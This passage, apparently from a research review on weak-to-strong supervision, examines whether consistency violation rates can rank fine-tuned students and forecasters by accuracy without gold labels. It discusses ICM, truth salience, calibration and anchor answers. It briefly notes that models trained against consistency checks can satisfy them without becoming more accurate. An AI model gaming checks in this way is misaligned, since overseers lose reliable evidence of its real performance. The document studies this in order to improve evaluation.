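where α sets the balance between the two terms. To calculate mutual predictability, the method hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others, and records the log-probability that the model gives to the hidden label. The sum is high when all the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model understands.

The paper's illustration has two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about which is more harmless, honesty or lying, and the other is about which is more harmless, writing correct code or cheating on its tests. Consistency requires exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves four ways to label them. One labeling favors honesty and cheating, and another favors lying and correct code. In these two, neither label helps to predict the other. The remaining two favor honesty and correct code, or lying and cheating.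 Both are coherent, but the model's understanding of harmlessness makes the first more likely.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly adds or revises a label and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it recover from a poor start.

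Models fine-tuned on these labels did almost as well as models fine-tuned on gold labels, and much better than contrast-consistent search:

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | ICM | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers on TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Judging solutions to math problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The TruthfulQA result is good evidence for the salience reply. The benchmark consists of questions about which many people hold false beliefs, so a human simulator should have done badly on it. However, Wen and colleagues concede that they can't check whether the model saw the test data during pretraining.

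Another task was to decide which of two blog posts was written by a man. The human labels were perfectly consistent, because nobody picked both posts in a pair, but only 60% were correct on a test of 100 pairs. ICM reached 80%, the same as gold labels. With 100 pairs, the people's long-run accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 69%, so they could have been guessing even though their labels were consistent.

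Removing the contradiction term made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but when the task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies, the search almost always ended by giving every comparison the same label. This resembles the supervisor that answers yes to everything, and a simple consistency rule was enough to prevent it. Wen and colleagues still regard mutual predictability as the more important term. Their method uses logic to exclude contradictory sets of labels and the model's prior knowledge to choose among the rest.

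They also designed a task that ICM couldn't solve. The correct answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun, but the instructions only asked which poem was better. This rule is simple and perfectly consistent, yet ICM did no better than chance because the model had no reason to associate the sun with quality. ICM finds the concept most natural to the model, even if the evaluator wants a different one.

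### Testing whether truth is the most salient option

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of getting true answers from a model without labels for the task, deliberately introducing features that could compete with truth. The methods included contrast-consistent search and a method related to ICM that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels.

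The researchers first asked which of two solutions to a math problem was correct and added a distracting feature to one of them at random. When the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most methods lost less than 5 points when the feature was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. We would expect this pattern if the methods follow whatever is most salient, since a person's opinion is probably more salient to a language model than the tense of a verb.

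A later experiment used political statements with two unrelated labels, one for accuracy and one for left or right political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method tracked political leaning. When it asked about accuracy, all but one type of method still tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. Labels based on political leaning can be as consistent as labels based on truth, so no negation check would have revealed the mistake.

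Combining several probes, or adding labeled examples from an easier task, helped in some cases but not reliably.

These results show that truth is not always the most salient coherent option, even when the model is prompted for it. They don't show how often another option is more salient in practice, because the researchers chose datasets with strong alternatives to truth. The tests of salience also used a model with only 8 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, ICM matched gold labels with a 70-billion-parameter model but fell somewhat short with an 8-billion-parameter one, so truth may become more salient as models improve.

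Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning on a weak supervisor's labels could make the problem worse. Even if truth is the most salient option in the pretrained model, thousands of labels that favor the longer proof can make length more salient.

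## Violation rates across fine-tuned students

A developer who fine-tunes one base model on weak labels gets many students that differ only in checkpoint, learning rate, loss function or the amount of noise in their labels. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether violation rates rank such students by accuracy. Burns and colleagues report no violation rates for their own students, though they list consistency among the properties that a student should have if it has learned the right thing and that may be measurable without gold labels.

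The available evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from how students' errors change during training, and from experiments that made a model more consistent and then measured its accuracy or its performance on other checks.

### How a student's errors change during training

Burns and colleagues found that students tended to improve early in training and then get worse, mainly when they were much larger than their supervisors. The decline often began well before the student had trained on all the data once, so it isn't ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it has trained on several times. When the student and supervisor were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

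Agreement with the supervisor is a more direct sign of imitation, and it was consistently high, often higher than the supervisor's own accuracy. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of the test questions and its student gives the same answer on 80%, the student must repeat the supervisor's errors on at least 10% of the questions, even if it agrees with every correct answer.

Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Pretrained models may have difficulty fitting a smaller model's mistakes from limited data. Human mistakes could be easier to fit, because language models learn from human text. In an extreme test, the researchers put the supervisor's answer in every prompt, which made imitation trivial. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

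An added confidence loss rewards the student for keeping confident predictions that contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also lowered the student's agreement with the supervisor, mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong.

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues built several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. Students quickly learned the errors when they fell on the longest prompts, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

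Ranking students by violation rate works only if the error correlation ρ is similar across them. A late checkpoint has probably learned more of its supervisor's systematic errors than an early one, and a student trained with the confidence loss has probably learned fewer than one trained without it. If those errors are coherent, ρ will differ between the students that the developer wants to compare.

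### Four invented checkpoints

Suppose a developer saves four checkpoints of one student and tests each on 1,000 negation pairs (2,000 questions). We can calculate the violation rates from ρ and the error rate ε using the earlier formula.

| Checkpoint | Error rate ε | Error correlation ρ | Violation rate | Contradictory pairs | Pairs with both answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.2 | 33.6% | 336 | 132 |
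| 2 | 20% | 0.3 | 22.4% | 224 | 88 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.6 | 11.8% | 118 | 121 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.85 | 5.6% | 56 | 222 |

The violation rate falls at every step, but the error rate falls only until checkpoint 3 and then rises, because the student has started to repeat its supervisor's errors on both questions of a pair. A developer who picks the lowest violation rate gets checkpoint 4, which is seven points less accurate than checkpoint 3. If the supervisor is 70% accurate and the ceiling model 90%, this choice reduces the PGR from 0.6 to 0.25.

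Violation rates still rank four of the six pairs of checkpoints correctly, and their rank correlation with the error rate is 0.4. Violation rates can therefore correlate positively with error rates and still lead to a bad choice of checkpoint. The developer needs to know how much accuracy is lost by that choice.

The outcome depends on how far ρ rises. With an error rate of 25%, checkpoint 4 would have had a higher violation rate than checkpoint 3 if ρ had stayed below about 0.69, and the developer would have chosen correctly. There seem to be no published measurements of ρ across real checkpoints, so it isn't clear how realistic the last row is.

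### Telling a model to be consistent

Changing a model's instructions is the easiest way to change its consistency, and Fluri and colleagues did this as a substitute for training. Besides the instruction to write out each question's negation, described earlier, they tried telling the model to restate the question in a standard form and answer that instead, hoping that different wordings would lead to the same restatement.

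The table shows the change in the share of strong violations, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Model | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write out the negation | GPT-3.5 | −15.5 | +10.5 | −17.6 |
| Write out the negation | GPT-4 | −8.0 | +4.8 | +9.8 |
| Restate in standard form | GPT-3.5 | −8.6 | +6.7 | −23.5 |
| Restate in standard form | GPT-4 | +1.7 | +1.9 | +3.9 |

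Paraphrase violations rose in all four cases, even when the instruction was meant to reduce them. The researchers suspect that the models restated the same question in different ways and that the instruction confused them. Both instructions made GPT-3.5 better at Bayes' rule and GPT-4 worse. Some of these changes reflect only a few questions, since the Bayes' rule test had 51 questions and the paraphrase test had 104.

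Nobody could measure accuracy because the events had not happened yet. But a developer comparing the two versions of GPT-4 in the second row would find a lower violation rate with the new instruction on the negation check and with the old instruction on the other two checks.

### Correcting one forecaster in rounds

The correction program that Paleka and colleagues applied to GPT-4o mini, called ArbitrageForecaster, offers a closer parallel to a series of checkpoints. The earlier comparison covered only its state after four rounds. The intermediate rounds give five versions of the same forecaster for each rule:

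| Rule used for correction | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Violation rate | 43% | 33% | 22% | 11% | 9% |
| | Brier score | 0.185 | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Negation and paraphrase | Negation violation rate | 43% | 30% | 18% | 9% | 6% |
| | Brier score | 0.185 | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.200 | 0.202 |
| Paraphrase | Violation rate | 27% | 22% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
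| | Brier score | 0.185 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | Violation rate | 27% | 22% | 19% | 16% | 20% |
| | Brier score | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.173 |

The rank correlation between the violation rate and the Brier score is about 0.9 for expected evidence, 0.8 for paraphrase, 0 for negation, and −1 for negation and paraphrase together. In the last series, each round made the forecaster more consistent on both rules but less accurate.

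In the negation series, accuracy fell only in the first round, after which violations and the Brier score both improved slightly. An evaluator who compared only rounds 1 to 4 would have found that the violation rate tracked accuracy, but would have missed that the uncorrected forecaster was more accurate than the forecaster from any of those rounds.

Paraphrase corrections help, possibly because they average a model's forecasts across several wordings of a question (on the log-odds scale), which cancels some random error. Negation corrections hurt, possibly because they average in forecasts for negated questions, which makes the original forecast worse if the model handles those questions badly. This explanation is a guess for GPT-4o mini, but the results of a newer study support it.

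### Training against violations

A developer can also penalize inconsistency during training. Burns and colleagues briefly tried this with weak-to-strong students. They had the strong model rephrase each training question and added a loss that rewarded giving the same answer to both versions. This brought no improvement on the datasets they tried, though they hadn't tuned the method carefully. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students slower to imitate those labels but didn't improve the final result either.

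In Dragonevskiy's experiments, a penalty on exploitable answers almost eliminated negation violations but lowered accuracy on new facts. Adding a second penalty, which required gold labels, restored accuracy. LoCo-LMs, a method presented at ICLR 2025, fine-tunes language models to be consistent with a supplied set of facts and rules. Because the supplied facts work much like gold labels, a gain in accuracy under such training wouldn't show that consistency had caused it.

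### Two ways to remove every violation

The most informative comparison so far comes from forecasting. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searches the web and answers each question separately. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write related questions for each question they took from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, which gave sets of about seven. Some were negations, and some formed monotonic chains, in which each event implies the next. Others completed a partition, a set of outcomes of which exactly one will happen, so their probabilities must add up to 1.

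They then fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to revise the forecasts. The model reads all the questions in a set along with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning, and gives a new probability for each question. Its training loss gives roughly equal weight to the Brier score on the original questions, violations of the three rules, and distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

The test set had 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics, all released after the Qwen model. The researchers compared their method with five alternatives and with four variants of it, each missing one component. The table shows the change relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements.

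| Method | Brier score | Negation | Partition | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained method** | −9.3% | −89% | −90% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −76% | −21% | −53% |
| Moving forecasts toward the average of their set | −0.9% | −15% | −1% | −24% |
| Moving forecasts toward 0 or 1 | +1.7% | +61% | −5% | +5% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
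| GPT-5.1 told to obey every rule | +4.0% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| **Trained, without the violation penalty** | −9.7% | −52% | −67% | −37% |
| Trained, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −85% | −87% | −79% |
| Trained, without related questions | −8.9% | −72% | −57% | −50% |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −22% | −19% | −2% |

Two methods removed every violation, so the violation rate can't show which one to use. Taking the nearest consistent forecasts improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while asking GPT-5.1 to revise its forecasts to obey all the rules worsened it by 4.0%.

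The trained method left some violations but was more accurate than either, and the differences are statistically clear. Its Brier score was 0.138, down from 0.152. Averaging ten runs did almost as well, and its gap in Brier score from the trained method could be due to chance.

Across the ten methods and the original forecasts, the rank correlation between negation violations and the Brier score is 0.19. Excluding the version of GPT-5.1 that had to obey every rule raises the correlation to 0.55. A single method designed to satisfy the checks can therefore greatly weaken a proxy that otherwise works moderately well.

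The variants are particularly relevant to choosing between students. Removing the violation penalty left accuracy about the same but made the remaining negation violations four times as large. Removing GPT-5.1's reasoning from the input kept violations almost as low as before but eliminated most of the accuracy gain.

GPT-5.1's results fit this pattern. It became more accurate but fixed few contradictions when it revised its forecasts with access to the reasoning. Given only the questions, the forecasts and the rules, it fixed all the contradictions but became less accurate.

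### How much of the error was contradiction

The same data can show how much of a forecaster's error a negation check could have detected. Let p be the forecast for an event, and let r be the probability that the forecast for its negation implies, so a forecast of 30% for the negation gives r = 70%. Let m be the midpoint of p and r, and let y be the outcome. Then

½[(p − y)² + (r − y)²] = (m − y)² + (p − r)²/4

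The left side is the average squared error of the two forecasts. An evaluator needs gold labels to calculate the midpoint's error but not the last term, which depends only on how far the forecasts contradict each other.

Yuan and colleagues report Brier scores for both the original and the negated questions, as well as the average squared contradiction, which is enough to fill in the formula:

| | GPT-5.1's forecasts | Trained method |
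|---|---|---|
| Brier score, original questions | 0.152 | 0.138 |
| Brier score, negated questions | 0.176 | 0.141 |
| Average of the two | 0.164 | 0.139 |
| Part due to contradiction | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Part due to the midpoint's error | 0.152 | 0.138 |

Contradiction accounted for only about 7% of GPT-5.1's squared error on these pairs. The rest would have remained even if every pair had been perfectly consistent. About 40% of the trained method's total improvement came from removing contradictions, and about 60% came from better midpoints.

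GPT-5.1 was also clearly worse on the negated questions, although they concern the same events. Moving each pair to its midpoint would therefore have removed every negation violation while leaving the Brier score on the original questions at 0.152. This supports the explanation that negation corrections failed to help GPT-4o mini because the consistent answer is a compromise between a better forecast and a worse one.

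Averaging ten runs, by contrast, cut the squared contradiction by three quarters without using any rule. Much of the contradiction therefore came from random variation between runs, and removing it also improved accuracy. Violation rates may well rank students correctly when they differ mainly in random error.

### Twelve runs from one base model

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned one Qwen model with their method and three of its variants, using three random seeds for each. The twelve resulting models are the closest published match to a developer's collection of students. However, they learned from real outcomes, so they could not have inherited a weak supervisor's errors.

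The table compares violations with the Brier score across the twelve runs. A positive correlation would mean that the more consistent runs were more accurate. The last column shows how often the more consistent run was also the more accurate one, among runs with the same training recipe but different seeds.

| Check | Rank correlation, all runs | Correct order, same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | −0.38 | 4 of 11, with one tie |
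| Partition | −0.20 | 6 of 12 |
| Monotonicity | −0.31 | 9 of 12 |

All three correlations are negative, mainly because of two of the variants. Every run without GPT-5.1's reasoning had fewer violations of each rule than any run without the violation penalty, but was also less accurate. A developer who compared one run from each group and picked the one with fewer violations of any rule would always have picked the less accurate run.

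The correlations are imprecise. Even if the twelve runs were independent, the 95% interval around −0.38 would run from about −0.78 to 0.25, and runs that share a recipe aren't independent. Still, the correlations make it unlikely that violation rates strongly predicted accuracy in this group.

Monotonicity violation rates predicted accuracy better among runs with the same recipe, where they ranked nine of the twelve pairs correctly. Chance would produce nine or more correct rankings about one time in ten, and most of the differences in accuracy were tiny. Still, the contrast with the overall correlation of −0.31 suggests that a developer should be more willing to use the rates to compare two seeds of one recipe than to compare two recipes, especially if one recipe penalizes violations and the other doesn't.

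### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would train many students on weak labels for a task whose gold labels exist but stay hidden until the end. One possible design is:

1. **Make the weak labels.** Use three supervisors of equal accuracy. One is an ordinary small model. The labels from another contain random errors, and those from the last follow a coherent wrong rule, such as preferring the longer proof. Add extra random noise to half of the training sets.
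2. **Train the students.** Fine-tune one base model with each supervisor, with and without extra noise, at three learning rates, with and without the confidence loss, and with three random seeds. This gives 108 runs. Saving eight checkpoints from each gives 864 students.
3. **Measure consistency.** Give every student the same negation, paraphrase, implication and conditional-probability checks, none of which appeared in training. Also record how often each student agrees with its supervisor on questions outside the training set.
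4. **Commit to a ranking.** For each check, rank the students and pick the best checkpoint of each run before anyone sees a gold label.
5. **Unseal the gold labels once.** Calculate each student's accuracy and its error correlation ρ on every check.

The single unsealing matters because evaluators who got repeated feedback, as Wen and colleagues' research agents did, could tune their checks until the checks matched accuracy on this task.

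The analysis should report a rank correlation for each check, separately for checkpoints within a run and for different runs. It should also report how much less accurate the checkpoints chosen by violation rate are than the best ones. It should compare this selection method with two simple alternatives, taking the last checkpoint and taking the one that agrees most with the weak labels. If a violation rate doesn't select better checkpoints than these alternatives, a positive correlation is of little practical use.

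Agreement with the supervisor needs a separate control, because a student that has learned more from its labels may become more accurate and more consistent at the same time. Suppose that across students the violation rate has a correlation of 0.5 with the error rate and −0.6 with agreement, and that the error rate has a correlation of −0.7 with agreement. The correlation between violations and errors with agreement held constant is

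[0.5 − (−0.6)(−0.7)] / √[(1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.7²)] = 0.14

Agreement would then already provide most of the information in the apparent signal. But late in training, students may agree more because they are copying errors, and holding agreement constant could reveal a link that copying had hidden.

The number of runs determines how precisely the correlation can be estimated, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other. With 108 independent runs, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.63, much narrower than in any of the existing studies. An evaluator would also need around 8,000 pairs per student to distinguish violation rates of 12% and 13% if the results were independent, though fewer would be enough if both students tend to fail the same pairs.

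Another group of students could train on the checks themselves, as some developers will. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy consistency rules without forecasting any better, and suggest having an adversary search for new checks that the model would probably fail. Comparing this group's results on familiar and new checks would show how quickly a check loses its value once developers train on it.

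The most useful result would probably be the difference between supervisors. Violation rates are most likely to track accuracy when label errors are random, because students tend to average those errors out. The supervisor with the coherent wrong rule is a harder test. If ρ rises during training only for that supervisor's students, their violation rates will keep falling after accuracy has peaked, as in the invented example. If ρ stays roughly constant for all three supervisors, developers could rank checkpoints by violation rate without knowing the value of ρ.

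## Adding the information that consistency lacks

For yes/no questions tested in negation pairs, only one number is missing: the share q of consistent pairs in which both answers are wrong. Each contradictory pair contains one error, so with a violation rate of v the error rate is exactly

ε = v/2 + (1 − v)q

An evaluator can measure v without gold labels, but not q. With v = 12%, the error rate is 6% if q is 0 and 11.3% if q is 6%. Information about q has to come from outside the model's own answers: from other models, verified facts, or gold labels.

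### Several classifiers and a set of rules

Platanios and colleagues estimate the error rates of several classifiers at once. Their main test case was NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a system that sorts noun phrases such as "shark" into categories such as "animal". The method works as follows:

1. Each classifier gives a probability that each phrase belongs to each category. The researchers add constraints of two kinds: some categories exclude each other (fish and bird), and some contain others (animal contains fish).
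2. The unknowns are the true categories of each phrase and each classifier's error rate in each category.
3. Rules connect the two. If a classifier isn't in error, its answer matches the truth, and if it is in error, the truth is the opposite. If a phrase is truly a bird, a classifier that calls it a fish is in error. If it is truly a fish, a classifier that denies it is an animal is in error.
4. All values lie between 0 and 1, so they can break a rule slightly or badly. A program finds the categories and error rates that break the rules least in total.

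In an illustration from Platanios and colleagues, one classifier gives a sparrow a 26% chance of being a bird and another gives it 84%. The method estimates 75%. The first classifier's answer is therefore 74% "no" while the estimated truth is 75% "yes", and these overlap by 0.74 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.49. This overlap pushes the classifier's estimated error rate for the bird category toward 0.49 or higher. A shark example pushes the estimate down, because the same classifier correctly gives the shark only a 5% chance of being a bird. The final estimated error rates for the category are 57% for the first classifier and 9% for the second.

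The main experiment used six classifiers and 553,940 noun phrases. With seven mutually exclusive categories, the estimated error rates were off by about 2.5 percentage points per classifier, compared with 4.0 points when the majority vote was treated as the truth. With eleven categories, some nested inside others, the errors were 3.0 and 5.1 points. The method was less impressive at ranking the classifiers. On the seven categories, the differences between estimated and true ranks added up to 3.7, compared with 7.7 for the majority vote and about 11.7 for a random order.

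The method also did well without any constraints. On a version of the noun-phrase task with four classifiers, its estimates were off by about a tenth of a point. But comparing each classifier with the majority vote worked almost as well there, because the vote was nearly always right and so served much like gold labels. Conference reviewers of the paper by Platanios and colleagues pointed out that it has no theoretical results, and one reviewer couldn't see why the method works without constraints.

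The computing cost is small, at about ten minutes on a 2013 laptop. The larger cost is obtaining several classifiers whose errors differ.

### When every classifier learned from one supervisor

The method assumes that classifiers that agree are probably right, which holds only if they don't usually make the same errors. Suppose six students learned from a supervisor that labels whales as fish. Each student classifies a whale as an animal and a fish, but not as a mammal. The students agree and break no constraint, so the method classifies whales as fish and estimates that none of the students made a mistake.

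The formula for two related questions also applies to two students answering the same questions. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of the questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they disagree on only 6.4%. An evaluator who assumed independence would estimate their error rate at 3.3%, about a sixth of the true rate.

Gorbett and colleagues saw this problem in practice. They used the Dawid-Skene method, a standard method from 1979 that assumes errors are independent given the correct answer, to estimate an upper bound on how often two models accept the same false claim. On movie reviews, the true rate exceeded this bound for most pairs of models.

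Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two replies was better. Among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average error correlation was 0.56. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

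independent votes, so these three judges are worth about 1.4. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second one to a group was worth only 0.11 of an independent judge. A developer who trains more seeds of the same student should therefore expect little new information. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models agree more often on wrong answers when they share a developer or an architecture, and when they are more accurate.

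Dropping the independence assumption makes the conclusions much weaker. In Corrada-Emmanuel's comparison of GPT-4 with a human panel, logic alone showed only that the lowest accuracy was at most 46%, while GPT-4's actual accuracy on ties was about 14%.

Combining classifiers can reveal a supervisor's random mistakes if the classifiers copied different mistakes. It can also reveal systematic errors that contradict each other, if they violate a constraint. It can reveal a wrong but logically consistent rule only if some of the classifiers learned from supervisors that don't follow that rule.

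### Anchor answers

An anchor is a question whose correct answer somebody has verified. One anchor can settle several related questions.

Suppose three students predict whether a server can handle 100 simultaneous users, 200, and so on up to 1,000. A server that can handle 500 can also handle 400, so there are 11 consistent sets of answers, one for each possible limit from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 100. The true limit is 700, but nobody knows this. Each student's answers are consistent, so all three violation rates are zero.

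The evaluator now runs an expensive load test with 600 users, and the server passes. This rules out every limit below 600 and leaves five consistent sets. If the evaluator tested 800 users instead, the server would fail, and eight consistent sets would remain.

| Limit the student predicts | Wrong answers | Proved by the test at 600 | Proved by the test at 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
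| 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 900 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each test exposes one of the bad students and misses the other. Together, the tests leave only two possible limits, 600 and 700. These give different answers to only one question, so a student that passes both tests is wrong on at most one question in ten.

Anchors must include cases where the supervisor is wrong. If the supervisor judges small loads correctly but large ones incorrectly, a test with a small load, such as 200 users, will only confirm the answer every student already gives. The easiest answers to verify are often the ones the supervisor got right, so anchors chosen for convenience can be useless for detecting a coherent wrong rule.

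The same applies to the student that always picks the longer of two proofs. An evaluator can expose this rule with a single pair in which the shorter proof is valid, but not with pairs in which the longer one is. If the student is wrong on 20% of pairs, ten random anchors have an 89% chance of including at least one of its errors. If it is wrong on 6%, the evaluator needs 49 anchors for a 95% chance.

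Each anchor requires verifying one answer, for example by running an experiment, checking a formal proof or waiting for an event. Platanios and colleagues' method can also use any available gold labels, so an evaluator can combine anchors with several classifiers. But anchors chosen because they are easy to verify give a biased estimate of the error rate.

### The No-Data Algorithm

The No-Data Algorithm, which de Wynter introduces in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (2025), is meant to show whether a model can label data correctly when there are no verified labels at all. It assumes that every correct label follows from a rubric, which is a list of yes/no criteria, and a rule for combining them, such as a majority vote. A verifier knows the rubric but not the combining rule. For each item:

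1. The model labels the item and produces a similar item that should get the same label.
2. The verifier picks one of two challenges at random. One is to show that the parts of the original item have counterparts in the new item that score the same on every criterion. The other is to show that the two items as wholes have the same scores.
3. If the model passes, the process repeats with another similar item, for up to r rounds. If it fails, the algorithm stops and may flip the label, with a probability set in advance.

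The measure of trust is the success rate, the share of items on which the model passes every round. According to De Wynter's theorem, a model that doesn't know the labels has a (1/4)^r chance of passing r rounds, or 1.6% for the three rounds used in the experiments. This looks too low, because a model that can always pass one challenge but never the other should pass a round half the time, and all three rounds 12.5% of the time.

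More seriously, neither challenge tests the label. Both compare scores on the criteria, so a model that scores items correctly but combines the scores wrongly can pass. In an experiment with strings of zeros and ones, a decision tree passed on 100% of the items, although only 62% of its labels were correct. OpenAI's o3-mini labeled 99.8% correctly and passed on 81%. Ranking the two by success rate would have put the less accurate one first. The theorem about accuracy avoids this problem by assuming that the model "lies" exactly when its label is wrong.

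The results were better in a more realistic test, where GPT-4.1 judged whether chatbot answers in West Frisian met six criteria. It passed on 86% to 88% of the items with the right rubric and on about 1% with a wrong one. A small Qwen model that wasn't known to be proficient in the language passed on about 35% with the right rubric. The algorithm can therefore help spot a model that doesn't know the task. But GPT-4.1 was also the verifier, so errors it made in both roles could go undetected, and de Wynter had used labeled data to choose the prompts.

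The algorithm needs few queries, but it requires a correct rubric and a verifier that can apply it, which are most of what is needed to produce gold labels. The algorithm can expose a student that has learned something other than the rubric, such as a preference for longer proofs, only if the verifier can judge the proofs' steps. If the rubric includes the supervisor's wrong rule, a student that follows that rule will pass.

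### A random sample of gold labels

The simplest way to learn how many consistent answers are wrong is to label some of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend doing this on a small scale before trusting a consistency filter in a new field. In their financial tests, about 6% of the consistent answers were wrong. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, the number of labels needed is roughly

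n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.06 and d = 0.02, this gives 542. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point quadruples this to about 2,170, while a margin of five points requires only 87. The evaluator doesn't know p beforehand, so it is sensible to start with a guess and label more answers if errors turn out to be more common than guessed. Finding no errors in 50 answers is still compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%, so a small sample without errors is only weak evidence that the error rate is low.

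This estimate doesn't assume independence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) similarly attributes the validity of two established gold-label methods to how people draw the sample, not to assumptions about how the model errs. A random sample can therefore reveal all three kinds of supervisor error, including a coherent wrong rule, in proportion to how often the student repeats them. It won't show which unlabeled answers are wrong.

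The sampled answers should come from different questions. If the 542 answers were to three variants each of about 181 questions, with an error correlation of 0.8 between variants, they would be equivalent to only about 208 independent answers. This estimate uses the formula that Hossain and colleagues apply to judges.

The labels also have to come from a source that doesn't share the supervisor's errors. If reviewers with the same outdated textbook label the sample, they will find no errors. And the evaluator can't leave out sampled questions that experts are unable to label. If experts can't label 10% of the sample and 6% of the remaining answers are wrong, the error rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 5.4% to 15.4%.

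Labeling answers is slow when the questions are hard. If an expert needs two hours for each answer, 542 labels take more than half a year of full-time work.

A cheaper judge can reduce the number of gold labels needed. In prediction-powered inference, a model judges every answer, and gold labels on a sample are used to correct its average. Suppose the model flags 5% of all answers as wrong, but on the labeled sample its flag rate is one percentage point below the true error rate. The corrected estimate is then 6%. If the flags have a correlation of 0.5 with the real errors, this method can save up to a quarter of the labels. With a correlation of 0.3, it can save up to about 9%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds constraints on the judge's reliability, which it estimates from the data. This cuts the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods,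 roughly the same benefit as 10% more labels.

Gold labels from other tasks are a poor substitute for labels from the same task. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among claims that two models both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 with labels from the same dataset and 0.64 with labels from other datasets. A simple confidence score that used no labels of shared errors reached 0.71.

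### Calibrating violation rates for one family of students

A labeled sample can also turn the violation rates of related students into accuracy estimates. Suppose a developer has many checkpoints from one base model, one supervisor and one training recipe:

1. The developer tests one checkpoint on negation pairs and finds a violation rate of 12%.
2. Experts label one question from each of 542 randomly chosen consistent pairs. One label settles both answers, and 6% of the pairs turn out to be wrong.
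3. The checkpoint's error rate is therefore 0.12/2 + 0.88 × 0.06 = 11.3%.
4. The error correlation is ρ = 1 − v/[2ε(1 − ε)] = 0.40.

A second checkpoint has a violation rate of 8%. If its ρ is also 0.40, the earlier formula gives an error rate of 7.2%. The 6% is accurate only to within two points, so the plausible range for this error rate is about 6.1% to 8.2%. Step 3 is exact apart from sampling error, but converting the second checkpoint's violation rate to an error rate also assumes that the model is equally accurate on both questions of a pair and right more than half the time.

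The conversion fails if the second checkpoint has learned more of its supervisor's systematic errors. If its ρ had risen to 0.7, its true error rate would be 15.8%, more than twice the estimate and higher than the first checkpoint's. A spot check of 100 of the second checkpoint's consistent pairs can reveal this, since we would expect three or four to be wrong if ρ were still 0.40 and about 13 if it were 0.7.

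It is safer to calibrate on several students, including early and late checkpoints from different seeds, and to test the conversion on students left out of the calibration. This needn't require more labels, because the developer can use a question's gold label to grade every student that answered it. The developer could also use those labels to grade a new checkpoint directly. Violation rates are most useful when the candidates are so close in accuracy that a few hundred labels can't separate them, since an evaluator can easily run thousands of unlabeled pairs.

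Students trained by a different supervisor, or with a recipe that penalizes contradictions, need their own calibration. Such a penalty can lower v without lowering q, and can even raise q if a student resolves a contradiction by changing the answer that was right.
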